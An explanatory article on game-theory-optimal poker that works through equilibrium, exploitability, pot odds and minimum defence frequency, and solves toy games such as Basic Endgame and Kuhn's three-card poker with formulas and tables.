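# Game-theory-optimal poker: why unexploitable play depends on the whole sequence of bets and cards

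## Hidden cards, complete strategies and what "unexploitable" means

Game-theory-optimal poker, or GTO, is a way of playing in which an opponent gains nothing by knowing the player's strategy. The name comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Strictly, a GTO strategy is one half of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Players also use the term loosely for the approximations they get from solvers, programs that compute near-equilibrium play for a given situation. Solvers have changed how professionals prepare. In Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It*, the former professional Liv Boeree recalls that players who refused to work with solvers mostly fell behind.

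The theory is simplest for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. Two-player poker is zero-sum if the casino takes no fee. Much of the research concerns heads-up (two-player) Texas hold'em.

### The rules of heads-up hold'em

Before each hand, one player posts a forced bet called the small blind and the other posts the big blind, which is usually twice as large. The dealer gives each player two private cards from a standard deck of 52. There are four rounds of betting, called streets. The first, preflop, comes before any shared cards are dealt. The others follow the flop (three shared cards), the turn (a fourth) and the river (a fifth). A player who faces no bet may check (decline to bet) or bet. A player who faces a bet may fold, call by matching it, or raise by putting in more. If one player folds, the other takes the pot without showing any cards.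 If nobody has folded after the river betting, both players show their cards, and the best five-card hand made from a player's two private cards and the five shared ones wins. The player with the small blind acts first preflop and second on every later street, and the players swap seats after each hand. Limit hold'em fixes the size of a bet, while no-limit hold'em allows any amount up to everything a player has in front of them. Betting all of it is called going all-in.

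### Ranges, information sets and strategies

The opponent's cards stay hidden until the end, so a player has to reason about the opponent's range, which is every hand the opponent could have, weighted by how likely it is. There are 1,326 possible two-card hands, all equally likely before any betting. After that, the weights depend on the opponent's strategy. Suppose an opponent always raises with a pair of aces, which comes in six combinations of suits, and raises one time in four with a seven and a two of different suits, which come in twelve. After a raise, the six combinations of aces count in full and the twelve of seven-two count as three, so aces are twice as likely as seven-two even though they are dealt half as often.

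Game theorists describe the same uncertainty using information sets. An information set contains all the histories of the game, meaning every card and action so far, that the player to act cannot tell apart. In poker, according to *Abstraction Agent* (2026), a player's private cards and the public history together identify the information set. A player with two sixes before the flop could be facing any of 1,225 opposing hands. By the river, with five shared cards on the table, 990 remain possible. The player must play the same way against all of these hands because they cannot see which one the opponent holds.

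A strategy gives a probability for every available action at every information set where the player might have to act. At one information set, for example, the player might call 70% of the time and raise 30%. The strategy is a complete plan, so a clerk could use it to play the whole session without asking the player anything.

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn wrote out such plans for a game with three cards and one round of betting. The second player holds one of the three cards and faces either a pass or a bet, which makes six situations. With two choices in each, there are 64 different plans, even without randomising. The second player uses only one of a plan's six instructions in any deal, but the other five still affect the result because the first player considers what the second player would do with each card before deciding whether to bet.

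For the same reason, a strategy has to cover situations that never come up when both sides play well. Even if no sensible opponent would bet a thirtieth of the pot on the river, the strategy needs a response to that bet, because a bad response could make the bet profitable, and sensible opponents would then start making it.

In real poker the plan is enormous. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (2013) reports about 3.194 × 10^14 information sets for heads-up limit hold'em. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, gives about 6 × 10^161 for the no-limit version played at the Annual Computer Poker Competition.

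Chess is also far too large for anyone to write out a full plan, but unlike poker players, both chess players see everything. Someone who takes over a half-finished game can in principle find the best move from the position on the board (along with a few details, such as whether castling is still legal) without knowing how the position arose. Schmid describes the textbook procedure, which starts from the finished games, works backwards one move at a time, and gives each position the value of its best continuation. This calculation doesn't use earlier play, and it always yields a best strategy that needs no randomness.

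In poker, the backward calculation depends on information from earlier in the hand. To value a call, a player needs to know how likely each history in the information set is, which depends on what the opponent would have done with each hand on earlier streets. Schmid shows that a program looking for the best reply to a known strategy must therefore first run forward from the deal to find the probability of every history, and only then work backwards. Two players can face the same pot and the same shared cards but be in very different situations, because their opponents reached that point with different ranges.

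### Equilibrium and its guarantee

A best response is a strategy that earns as much as possible against a given opponent. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others. For two-player zero-sum games, a guarantee follows from this definition by a short argument.

Write u(S, X) for the first player's average winnings when the first player uses strategy S and the second uses X. Let A and B be the two halves of an equilibrium, and let v = u(A, B). The second player cannot gain by leaving B. Whatever the second player fails to gain, the first player does not lose, and so

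u(A, X) ≥ v for every strategy X.

"Every strategy" includes one that an opponent designed after studying A for years. The first player can therefore publish A in advance without becoming exploitable, as long as the private cards and the results of any random choices stay secret.

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, says why such a strategy exists:

max over S of min over X of u(S, X) = min over X of max over S of u(S, X) = v.

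On the left, the first player announces a strategy and the second player picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the second player has to announce first. By the theorem, announcing second gives no advantage, provided that players may randomise. The number v is the value of the game.

The value of a particular seat need not be zero. In Kuhn's three-card game, the first player loses an average of one eighteenth of the opening stake per hand when both sides play optimally. A first player who uses an equilibrium strategy loses no more than this on average, whatever the opponent does. If the players take each seat equally often, the two values cancel, and as Schmid points out, a player with an equilibrium strategy for both seats cannot lose on average to anyone. That player can still lose heavily over a month, because the guarantee applies only to the average.

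Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this guarantee. For a first-player strategy S,

exploitability of S = v − min over X of u(S, X).

A strategy's exploitability is how much more an opponent makes with a best response to it than at equilibrium. This is equivalent to the definition in *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025). Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero only for equilibrium strategies. Researchers often average it over the two seats. *Abstraction Agent* does this and expresses the result as a fraction of the pot.

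Exploitability measures the worst case, so it can be a poor guide to general strength. Schmid gives the example of a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play, which makes it as exploitable as a program that resigns every game.

### Unexploitable does not mean most profitable

Rock-paper-scissors shows what an unexploitable strategy guarantees and what it gives up. Count a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. A player who announces a fixed throw loses every round to a competent opponent. If the player instead announces that they will choose each throw with probability one third, independently of earlier rounds, they average zero against any opponent, including a weak one. This is the equilibrium strategy, and the value of the game is zero.

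Now suppose that the opponent always throws paper. The equilibrium player still wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties a third. A player who switches to scissors wins all of them, but has taken on a strategy that loses every round to rock. There are compromises in between:

| Strategy | Average against "always paper" | Average against the best counter-strategy |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 |
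| Half scissors, a quarter rock, a quarter paper | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| Always scissors | +1 | −1 |

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) describes the same trade-off in poker. Equilibrium strategies are safe, but they win less than they could against opponents who play badly.

The comparison with rock-paper-scissors is limited, though, because an equilibrium player in that game earns nothing from an opponent's errors, while some errors in poker cost money against any opponent. A player who folds an unbeatable hand on the river loses the pot even if the opponent hasn't adapted to that habit.

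Two players who keep adapting to each other don't always reach an equilibrium, a point where neither can improve by changing strategy alone, although Scientific American suggests that they eventually will. In rock-paper-scissors, if each player in turn switches to the best reply to the other's last throw, they cycle endlessly from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Computing an equilibrium takes a more careful procedure than reacting to the opponent's last move.

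### From Borel to Nash

Poker was part of game theory from the start. The French mathematician Émile Borel worked on two-person zero-sum games in the 1920s. According to Banks, in *Toward a History of Game Theory [Reviews]*, Borel established the minimax result for games with three and with five strategies in his notes before von Neumann proved it in general. Von Neumann played poker occasionally and not very well. According to Stanford's *Von Neumann and the Development of Game*, he saw that probability theory alone does not tell a person how to play poker, and he wanted to describe bluffing formally.

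Borel published a model of poker in 1938, and von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern included a similar one in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. Ferguson and Ferguson solve both in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*. Each player puts in one unit and receives a random number between 0 and 1 as a hand. The first player can bet a fixed amount, which the second player then calls or folds to. In von Neumann's version, the first player can check instead of betting, and the higher number then wins the pot at once.

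When the bet equals the pot of two units, the first player should bet with hands above 7/9 or below 1/9 and check the rest. The second player should call with hands above 5/9. Bets with the high hands are value bets, which profit when a worse hand calls, and bets with the low hands are bluffs, which profit only when a better hand folds. One bet in three is a bluff, and the first player wins an average of one ninth of a unit per deal.

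The very worst hands are the best ones to bluff with because they win least often after a check. A hand of 0.4 wins 40% of the time after a check, while a hand of 0.05 wins 5% of the time. The two are about equally good as bluffs, since any hand below 5/9 loses if the second player calls correctly.

Borel's version differs in one rule: a first player who does not bet has to fold. A weak hand is therefore worth nothing unless the player bets it. With the same bet of two units, the first player must bluff with half of the hands below 1/2, but the choice of which half does not affect the value of the game. All of these strategies are unexploitable, but Ferguson and Ferguson show that some gain more than others from the same mistake by an opponent. If the second player calls too often with weak hands, the first player gains most by bluffing with the best of the hands below 1/2, since some of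 those bluffs will then win at the showdown.

In 1950 Kuhn published the three-card game and found bluffing in its solution too, contrary to the view that bluffing is a matter of psychology that mathematics cannot explain. Real poker was still too complex to analyse, but Kuhn held that the only obstacle was computation. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium if players may randomise. Nash noted that for two-player zero-sum games this is equivalent to von Neumann's theorem, and that each player's average result is the same in every equilibrium. With more than two players, average results can differ between equilibria.

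### What the player at the table does not know

Scientific American opens with a hold'em hand that looks simple. Two players remain, no shared cards are out, and one player has gone all-in. The other holds a pair of sixes and must call or fold, with no more betting to follow. That player can count the pot, the bet and the cards.

Suppose the pot and bet sizes make a call profitable if the sixes win more than 45% of the time. If the opponent goes all-in with any two cards, sixes win about 63% of the time and the player should call. If the opponent does it only with pairs of sevens or better and with ace-king, sixes win about 28% of the time and the player should fold. The player sees the same cards and the same bet in both cases, so the right decision depends on the opponent's strategy, including what the opponent would have done with the hundreds of hands they turn out not to hold.

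The number of weak hands the opponent can profitably push all-in depends on how often the player folds, which in turn should depend on how many weak hands the opponent pushes. The player therefore can't look up a correct range for the opponent and treat it as fixed.

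## What pot odds settle: one last bet

In the example with the pair of sixes, a call was profitable only if the player won more than 45% of the time. That threshold comes from pot odds, which compare the cost of a call with what the caller stands to win. Pot odds are simplest to study on the river, where no more cards can change the result, when one player makes a single bet and the opponent can only call or fold.

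### Three numbers from one pot and one bet

Let P be the pot before the bet and b the size of the bet. We treat the money already in the pot as belonging to nobody, so a player who folds neither wins nor loses anything from that point on.

A caller puts in b to win the pot and the bet, P + b. If the caller has the better hand with probability p, a call earns p(P + b) − (1 − p)b on average. This is zero when

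p = b / (P + 2b).

A player who calls a bet of 100 into a pot of 100 breaks even by winning one time in three. In *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019) work through a bet of 10 into a pot of 30, where the caller has to win one time in five to break even.

The bettor has a different sum to do. Someone who bets a hand that cannot win a showdown risks b to win P. If the opponent folds with probability f, the bluff earns fP − (1 − f)b, which is zero when

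f = b / (P + b).

For 100 into 100, the opponent has to fold half the time. To keep hopeless bluffs from making money, the opponent must therefore continue with at least the remaining share of their range:

1 − f = P / (P + b).

Players call this the minimum defence frequency, or MDF. For a pot-sized bet, the MDF and the fold rate that a bluff needs are both 50%, which makes them easy to mix up. They separate at other sizes:

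| Bet into a pot of 100 | Caller's break-even chance | Fold rate a hopeless bluff needs | MDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 17% | 20% | 80% |
| 50 | 25% | 33% | 67% |
| 100 | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 40% | 67% | 33% |

Ganzfried and Chiswick use α for the MDF, but Mobius Poker Coaching's *The Three Pillars of Poker Theory* uses it for the fold rate, so there the MDF is 1 − α.

The break-even chance applies to one hand, and the MDF to a whole range. The poker coach Young confuses the two in *The Fight Is On*. For a bet of 100 into 200, Young correctly works out that a call needs to win 25% of the time, but then advises calling with the best 25% of hands to avoid being exploitable, when the MDF is 67%. An opponent could bluff with any hand against that plan and earn an average of 0.75 × 200 − 0.25 × 100 = 125 per bluff.

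Folding too often costs more against a large bet than against a small one, because each extra percentage point of folding raises a bluff's average profit by a hundredth of P + b. With a pot of 100, folding five percentage points too often costs about 7 per bluff when the bet is a third of the pot, and 15 when it is twice the pot.

### Basic Endgame

In *The Endgame in Poker*, Ferguson and Ferguson solve a very small game, Basic Endgame, in which the right bluffing rate and the right calling rate depend on each other. They take the name from an unpublished 1976 paper by Cutler.

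Their example comes from five-card stud, in which each player ends with four cards face up and one face down. The bettor shows a five, six, seven and eight of mixed suits. The opponent shows two kings, a two and a three. The bettor makes a straight and wins if their hidden card is a four or a nine, and otherwise loses, whatever the opponent has face down. Players call the opponent's hand a bluff-catcher because it beats every bluff and loses to every value bet.

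In the model, the bettor has a sure winner with probability w and a sure loser otherwise. Both players know w, but only the bettor knows which hand it is. If the bettor checks, the stronger hand takes the pot. If the bettor bets b, the caller calls or folds. The bettor should always bet a winner, because a check wins just the pot and a bet wins at least that much. The remaining questions are how often the bettor should bet a loser and how often the caller should call.

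Take w = 1/2, a pot of 100 and a bet of 100. The bettor's average takings are:

| | Caller always folds | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Bettor never bluffs | 50 | 100 |
| Bettor always bluffs | 100 | 50 |

In the bottom right cell, for instance, the bettor wins 200 half the time and loses 100 the other half. No cell is an equilibrium. If the bettor never bluffs, the caller should always fold. But then the bettor should always bluff, so the caller should always call, and the bettor should go back to never bluffing. As in rock-paper-scissors, both players have to randomise.

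Ferguson and Ferguson find the right probabilities with what they call the indifference principle. If a player's optimal strategy mixes two actions, both must earn the same, since otherwise the player would use only the better one. Each player's frequencies must therefore make the other player indifferent between the two actions they mix.

Start with the caller, who calls with probability c. A bettor with a loser gets nothing by checking and (1 − c)P − cb by bluffing. These are equal when

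c = P / (P + b),

which is the MDF, here one half.

Now suppose the bettor bluffs with a fraction β of the losers. A caller who calls wins P + b from the bluffs, which turn up with probability (1 − w)β, and loses b to the winners, which turn up with probability w. Folding is worth nothing, so the caller is indifferent when (1 − w)β(P + b) = wb, or

β = w/(1 − w) × b/(P + b).

With w = 1/2 and a pot-sized bet, the bettor should bluff with half of the losers. In 100 deals the bettor then bets 50 winners and 25 losers, so one bet in three is a bluff, which matches the caller's break-even chance. The same match holds for every value of w at which both players mix, so bluffs make up b/(P + 2b) of all bets. This share rises with the size of the bet but stays below 50%. A table in Card Player's *Thoughts on Game Theory* gives 17% for a quarter-pot bet and 40% for a bet of twice the pot.

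The bettor's winning hands earn 100 when the caller folds and 200 when the caller calls, or 150 on average. The losing hands earn nothing on average, whether the bettor checks or bluffs. Since each kind of hand comes up half the time, the bettor averages 75 from the pot of 100, compared with 50 if there were no betting. The extra 25 comes entirely from calls against winning hands, but the bettor also needs to bluff, because otherwise the caller would always fold.

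The caller has to call half the time so that the bettor can't gain by changing strategy. Against this bettor, calling and folding both average zero, so always folding would do no worse. But a bettor who noticed could start bluffing with every losing hand and take the full 100 each time.

The formula for the call rate does not contain w, the probability that the bettor has the winning hand. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* (Friedman, 1971) solves the case of a bettor who has the winning hand a quarter of the time in pot-limit poker, where the largest legal bet is the size of the pot. The bettor should bluff with only a sixth of the losing hands, while the caller should still call half the time.

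### How much to bet

A winner earns the pot plus b whenever the caller calls. At equilibrium, the bettor's average takings are therefore

wP(P + 2b) / (P + b).

The bettor's average take increases with the bet size b. For w = 1/2 and a pot of 100, it is 67 with a half-pot bet, 75 with a pot-sized bet and 83 with a bet of twice the pot. Larger bets are called less often, but a winning hand still earns more from calls on average. Increasing the bet from 100 to 200 cuts the call rate from a half to a third, but the average amount a winning hand earns from calls rises from 50 to 67.

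Cutler studied the game in which the bettor may choose any size up to a maximum B. No size does better than the maximum, whether the bettor has a winner or is bluffing. When both players mix, betting less is a mistake that the caller can profit from without risk.

If the maximum bet is 200 and the bettor bets 100 into a pot of 100, the caller can call anywhere from 1/2 to 2/3 of the time without being exploitable. Below 1/2, the bettor could profit by bluffing with small bets. Above 2/3, the bettor would collect more with a winning hand by betting small than the average of 67 from betting 200. If the caller calls 60% of the time, a small bluff loses 20 on average and a small bet with a winning hand collects 60 instead of 67, so betting small is worse for the bettor in both cases.

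In *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2022) proves the same range of call rates for a version with whole-dollar bets and asks which rate the caller should use. Several standard ways of choosing among equilibria rule out none of the rates in that range. Ganzfried proposes assuming that the opponent is as rational as possible apart from having made the small bet, which gives a call rate of 5/9.

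Cutler's advice to bet the maximum depends on the caller knowing nothing about the bettor's card. Ferguson and Ferguson also consider a caller who sometimes holds a card that proves the bettor is bluffing. Suppose this happens in a quarter of the deals in which the bettor has a loser, with w = 1/2 as before. The best bet is the size of the pot, which brings in 67. A bet of twice the pot brings in 61, and a bet of three times the pot gains nothing over checking, because the caller can fold unless the bluff is certain.

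The advice also depends on every hand being a sure winner or a sure loser. In von Neumann's game, where hands are random numbers between 0 and 1, the pot is again the best size if the players fix the bet before the deal, but the choice of size makes little difference. With a pot of 100, Ferguson and Ferguson's formula for the value of the game gives the bettor an average of 55.6 with a pot-sized bet and 55 with a bet of half or twice the pot. Spears (2026) explains in *Limit Continuous Poker* that very large bets are too risky with most hands and very small ones win too little. A bettor who can choose any size after seeing the hand takes about 57 on average, making the largest value bets with the strongest hands and the largest bluffs with the weakest.

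### When the bettor has too few losers

The formula for β can give a number above 1, which would mean bluffing with more losers than the bettor has. This happens when w is greater than

(P + b) / (P + 2b),

which is two thirds for a pot-sized bet. From that point on, the bettor should bet every hand and the caller should fold every time.

At w = 3/4, for example, only one bet in four can be a bluff, and the caller needs to win one call in three to break even. A call loses 25 on average, since 1/4 × 200 − 3/4 × 100 = −25. By the MDF formula, the caller should still call half the time, losing an average of 12.5 per deal. The bettor's bluffs make money if the caller always folds, but to stop them the caller would have to call too many bets made with winning hands. Ganzfried and Chiswick give the extreme case, in which the bettor always has the best possible card and the caller always has the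 worst, so the caller should never call.

Young describes a fold that looks similar but has a different justification. A cautious opponent bets 5 into a pot of 200 on the river. The caller needs to win just 2.4% of the time, and the MDF is almost 98%. Young still recommends folding, because this opponent never bluffs and never bets a worse hand for value. That is good advice if the read is right, but a fold that exploits an opponent's weakness can itself be exploited. An opponent who expected it could bet 5 with any two cards and win the pot. In Basic Endgame with w above two thirds, folding every time is an equilibrium strategy, so the bettor can't exploit it.

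### When the bluffing hand could win by checking

The MDF calculation also assumes that the bluffer gives nothing up. In real poker, even a weak hand sometimes wins if both players check. Let v be the average amount that the bluffing hand would win by checking. The bettor is then indifferent between bluffing and checking when (1 − c)P − cb = v, so the caller should call with probability

c = (P − v) / (P + b).

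With a pot of 100, a bet of 100 and v = 10, the caller needs to call 45% of the time instead of 50%. The caller can fold more often because a bluff now has to earn more than 10 to beat a check. Mobius Poker Coaching gives this as the reason solvers defend somewhat less than the MDF on the river.

The models of Borel and von Neumann, which differ only in what happens when the first player doesn't bet, show the correction at work. Ferguson, Ferguson and Gawargy, in *Uniform(0,1) Two-Person Poker Models*, add versions in which the second player has more options. In each game, the first player is indifferent about bluffing with one particular hand, and v is what that hand wins by not betting. For a pot of 100 and a pot-sized first bet:

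| Rules | v | How often the second player calls or raises |
|---|---|---|
| Borel: a player who does not bet folds | 0 | 50% |
| Von Neumann: a check leads to a showdown | 11.1 | 44.4% |
| As von Neumann, but the second player may raise a bet | 9.5 | 45.2% |
| As von Neumann, but the second player may bet after a check | 0 | 50% |

The formula reproduces all four frequencies. The hand in the last row, 1/12, beats one opposing hand in twelve, but after a check it never reaches a showdown it would win, because the second player would bluff with all of those weaker hands and the first player would fold. Even on the last street, the value of a check depends on what the opponent would do next as well as on the strength of the hand.

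### Where the chance of winning comes from

To make a decision using pot odds, a player must first estimate the chance of winning. As Ganzfried and Chiswick point out, this requires assuming a range for the opponent. Basic Endgame avoids this step by giving both players the value of w. At a real table, the players would have to work out w from the three earlier rounds of betting. Ferguson and Ferguson call the result "an extraordinarily complex entity" and add that it would be remarkable if both players arrived at the same number.

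In the stud hand, eight of the 44 unseen cards are fours or nines, so w = 8/44, or 18%. Ferguson and Ferguson use this figure as an illustration, and they get it by assuming that the hidden card comes last. In real stud the hidden card comes first, so the bettor knew it during every earlier round and could have folded because of it.

If the bettor would have stayed in the hand with any hidden card, w is 18%, and the caller should call a pot-sized bet half the time. Suppose instead that the bettor would have folded earlier without a four, a nine or a card that makes a pair. Twelve unseen cards make a pair, so w rises to 8/20, or 40%. The caller should still call half the time, but the bettor should now bluff with a third of the losing cards instead of a ninth. If the bettor would have stayed in only with a four, a nine or an eight, w is 8/11, or 73%, and the caller should always fold. The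 face-up cards, the pot and the bet are the same in all three cases, and a call has to win one time in three to break even.

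## Same card, same price, different answer: three-card poker solved

In Basic Endgame, both players know from the start how often the bettor has a winning hand. In Kuhn's three-card game, that proportion depends on what the players would have done earlier in the hand, but the game is still small enough to solve with pencil and paper. Either player can hold the middle card and face the same bet into the same pot with the same chance of winning. The two players can need to call at different rates even though their pot odds are the same.

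### The rules

The deck has a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts in an ante, a compulsory payment of 1, and receives one card. The third card stays face down. The first player either checks or bets 1. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player either checks, which leads to a showdown, or bets 1. If the second player bets, the first player calls or folds. Nobody can raise, and the higher card wins a showdown.

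Every bet is therefore 1 into a pot of 2. A caller pays 1 to win 3, so they break even by winning a quarter of the time. The minimum defence frequency (MDF) is 2/3.

Some choices are easy. A player facing a bet should always call with the King and never with the Jack. The second player should bet the King after a check, since this is the last chance to win more than the ante. Nobody should bet the Queen, because a Jack will fold and a King will call. The first player does better to check the Queen and decide whether to call if the second player bets. Calling then loses no more to a King than betting would have, and it may win an extra unit from a bluffing Jack.

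Five probabilities remain:

- a, the first player's chance of betting the Jack
- k, the first player's chance of betting the King
- q, the first player's chance of calling with the Queen after a check and a bet
- c, the second player's chance of calling a bet with the Queen
- j, the second player's chance of betting the Jack after a check

### Solving the game by indifference

The second player can't always bluff or never bluff, and neither player can always call or never call with a Queen, because the opponent's best reply would make either fixed choice a mistake. As in Basic Endgame, each player has to bluff and call at frequencies that leave the other player indifferent.

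Suppose the second player holds the Queen and faces a bet. The first player bets a Jack with probability a and a King with probability k. Compared with folding, calling gains 3 against the Jack and loses 1 against the King, so calling and folding are equal when 3a = k. The first player must therefore bet the King three times as often as the Jack. Since k can't exceed 1, a can't exceed 1/3.

A first player holding the Queen has a similar choice after checking and facing a bet. The second player bets every King and a fraction j of the Jacks, so calling and folding have the same expected value when 3j = 1. The second player should therefore bluff with a third of the Jacks.

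Now take the first player's Jack. Checking it wins nothing, because it loses every showdown and folds to every bet. Betting it wins the pot of 2 if the opponent has the Queen and folds, and loses 1 otherwise. The opponent is equally likely to have the Queen or the King, so the bluff breaks even when

2(1 − c) − c − 1 = 0,

which gives c = 1/3.

When the second player has the Jack and sees a check, the first player has either a Queen, with weight 1, or a King that did not bet, with weight 1 − k. A bluff breaks even when

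2(1 − q) − q − (1 − k) = 0,

so q = (1 + k)/3, or a + 1/3.

The first player's King is the remaining case. A bet wins an extra unit if a Queen calls, and a check wins an extra unit if a Jack bluffs. Each happens a third of the time when the opponent has that card, so the first player can bet the King as often as they like, provided that the Jack and the Queen follow suit. The full solution is:

| Decision | Jack | Queen | King |
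|---|---|---|---|
| First player opens with a bet | a | 0 | 3a |
| First player calls after checking | 0 | a + 1/3 | 1 |
| Second player calls a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Second player bets after a check | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The first player has a family of equilibrium strategies, one for each a from 0 to 1/3, while the second player has only one. Loriente and Diez (2023), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Kuhn Poker*, checked that there are no other equilibria. Each of the five probabilities can be zero, one or in between, which gives 243 combinations, and they ruled out all but three. Those three correspond to a = 0, a = 1/3 and the values in between.

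Kuhn first wrote the solution as probabilities over complete plans, which makes it look much more complicated, with twelve basic strategies for the first player. These reduce to the single parameter when each situation has its own probability instead.

At a = 0 the first player never bets, so the second player never has to call. The second player must still be ready to call with a Queen exactly a third of the time. If they called less often, the first player could profit by bluffing with Jacks, and if they called more often, the first player could profit by betting Kings.

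### Why the first player loses 1/18

To find the value of the game, count the antes as the players' own money, so that each hand costs the loser 1 or 2. There are six equally likely deals. Adding up the first player's results over all of them gives an average of

(1/6) × [a(1 − 3c) + q(3j − 1) + k(c − j) − j].

When c and j are both 1/3, the first three terms vanish and the average is −1/18. Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005) point out in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* that the first player loses exactly 1/18 per hand against an equilibrium opponent however they set a, q and k, as long as they avoid outright blunders such as calling with the Jack.

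Kuhn thought it remarkable that the first player is at a disadvantage, and suggested that the disadvantage comes from having to take the initiative. The first player has the advantage in von Neumann's game, where a check ends the betting. In Kuhn's game, the second player can bet after a check, which gives some information about the first player's card.

### Two Queens at the same price

In both positions, a player with a Queen pays 1 to call a bet and stands to win 3. When the second player holds the Queen and faces a bet, the first player is three times as likely to have a King as a Jack, so a call wins a quarter of the time. When the first player checks a Queen and then faces a bet, the second player is betting every King and a third of the Jacks, so a call again wins a quarter of the time. By pot odds, calling and folding are equally good in both cases.

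Because calling and folding tie, a player can call at any rate without losing anything against the current opponent. A safe rate must also prevent an opponent holding the Jack from profiting by bluffing. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) explains more generally that equilibrium frequencies come from indifference and from beliefs about hidden cards, so they cannot be reduced to a single best action.

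Consider a bluff by the second player's Jack. The first player then has a Queen or a King, and in 60 such deals each turns up 30 times. The number of Kings that the first player has already bet determines how many are left to call after a check:

| Share of Kings bet | Kings checked | Queens checked | Calls needed (2/3) | Calls from Queens | Queen's calling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 1/3 |
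| Half | 15 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 1/2 |
| All | 0 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 2/3 |

In each row, the checking range as a whole calls two thirds of the time, which is the MDF. The MDF applies without correction because the bluffing Jack could never have won by checking. After checking, the first player calls with every King and with enough Queens to reach two thirds. Betting more Kings at the start leaves fewer to call with later, so the first player must call more often with Queens.

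The second player has made no decision before facing a first bet, so when the first player has a Jack, the second is equally likely to hold a King or a Queen. In 60 such deals, the 40 calls come from 30 Kings and 10 Queens, so the second player's calling rate with a Queen is always one third. The first player calls with a Queen at that rate only if they check every King.

One member of the first player's family of strategies uses the same calling rate for both Queens, but the rates must differ when the bet is smaller than the ante. Kuhn found that each player then has only one equilibrium strategy, and that the first player bets every King. With a bet of half an ante, either player calling with a Queen pays 0.5 to win 2.5 and wins one time in six. The MDF is now 80%. The first player has no Kings after checking, so that player's Queens must call 80% of the time. The second player still has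 Kings, which call every bet, so that player's Queens need to call only 60% of the time.

If the bet is more than one ante but less than two, the first player should check every card. If it is two antes, neither player bluffs and the value of the game is zero.

Pot odds give a definite answer once the opponent leaves equilibrium. Loriente and Diez consider a first player who bets every King but bluffs and calls slightly too often, betting the Jack 43% of the time instead of 33% and calling with the Queen 77% of the time instead of 67%. The second player now wins about 30% of calls with the Queen, so they should always call with it. They should never bluff with the Jack. The equilibrium strategy would still earn the second player an average of 0.056 per hand, but these two changes raise that to 0.106.

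### Which equilibrium a program finds

Computer solutions of this game can recommend different calling rates for the first player's Queen and all be correct. The solver in Leal's *The Curvature Shadow* (2026) settled on betting the Jack 18% of the time, which corresponds to calling with the Queen 51% of the time. Adjusting one setting moved the Jack's betting rate between 17.9% and 18.9%, and each result was an exact equilibrium to within the computer's precision. Murgoci and colleagues tested their own program against an equilibrium opponent that bets the Jack a third of the time (a = 1/3) and calls with the Queen 67% of the time.

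The choice between these strategies can matter to a player trying to learn an opponent's habits. Hoehn and colleagues simulated 200-hand matches in which the first player began with one of the equilibrium strategies and later switched to exploiting the second player's mistakes. Starting strategies that bet the King more than 70% of the time did best because they revealed more about how the second player responds.

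### A losing mixture of two equilibria

Suppose a player bets every King, as at a = 1/3, but calls with the Queen only a third of the time, as at a = 0. The player still bets the Jack a third of the time, which is the correct ratio to the King. Each of these choices belongs to an equilibrium strategy.

Together they give the opponent an easy profit. When the second player has the Jack and sees a check, the first player must have the Queen, because a King would have bet. That Queen folds two thirds of the time, so a bluff earns an average of

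2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 1 = 1.

The second player should therefore bluff with every Jack instead of a third of them. The first player has the Queen and the second player the Jack in one deal out of six. Compared with equilibrium play, the extra bluffs earn

1/6 × 2/3 × 1 = 1/9

of an ante per hand. The second player cannot gain anything more by changing how often the Queen calls, because bets still come from three Kings for every Jack. The first player's average loss rises from 1/18 to 1/6, which is three times as much.

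The opposite combination is also a mistake, but it loses less. If the first player checks every Jack and King but calls with two thirds of the Queens, the second player should stop bluffing. The first player then calls Kings with Queens too often, and the average loss rises from 1/18 to 1/9.

An equilibrium opponent would not take advantage of either mistake. It bluffs with a Jack a third of the time, so the first player does equally well calling or folding with a Queen, and the average loss stays at 1/18. A player who practises only against an equilibrium strategy could therefore use the losing mixture for thousands of hands without seeing any change in average results.

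### Exchanging whole strategies

Equilibrium strategies are interchangeable in two-player zero-sum games, but only as complete plans. Suppose A with B is one equilibrium and A′ with B′ is another. A guarantees the first player at least the value of the game against any opponent, and B′ keeps the first player from getting more. When A is played against B′, the first player therefore gets exactly the value, and neither player can gain by changing strategy. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, calls this property interchangeability.

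Outside zero-sum games, players can do badly if each follows a different equilibrium. In one of Nash's examples, two players each choose between two options. Both win 1 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't. Matching on either option is an equilibrium, but if each player follows a different equilibrium, their choices don't match and both lose 10.

In Kuhn's game, the first player can safely switch between complete equilibrium strategies from hand to hand. For example, they could toss a coin before each deal and follow the a = 0 strategy after heads and the a = 1/3 strategy after tails. On average, they would bet a sixth of their Jacks and half of their Kings, and call with half of their Queens, which is the equilibrium strategy at a = 1/6. The losing mixture always takes its play with the King from one strategy and its play with the Queen from another, so the number of Kings in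 the checking range no longer matches how often the Queens call.

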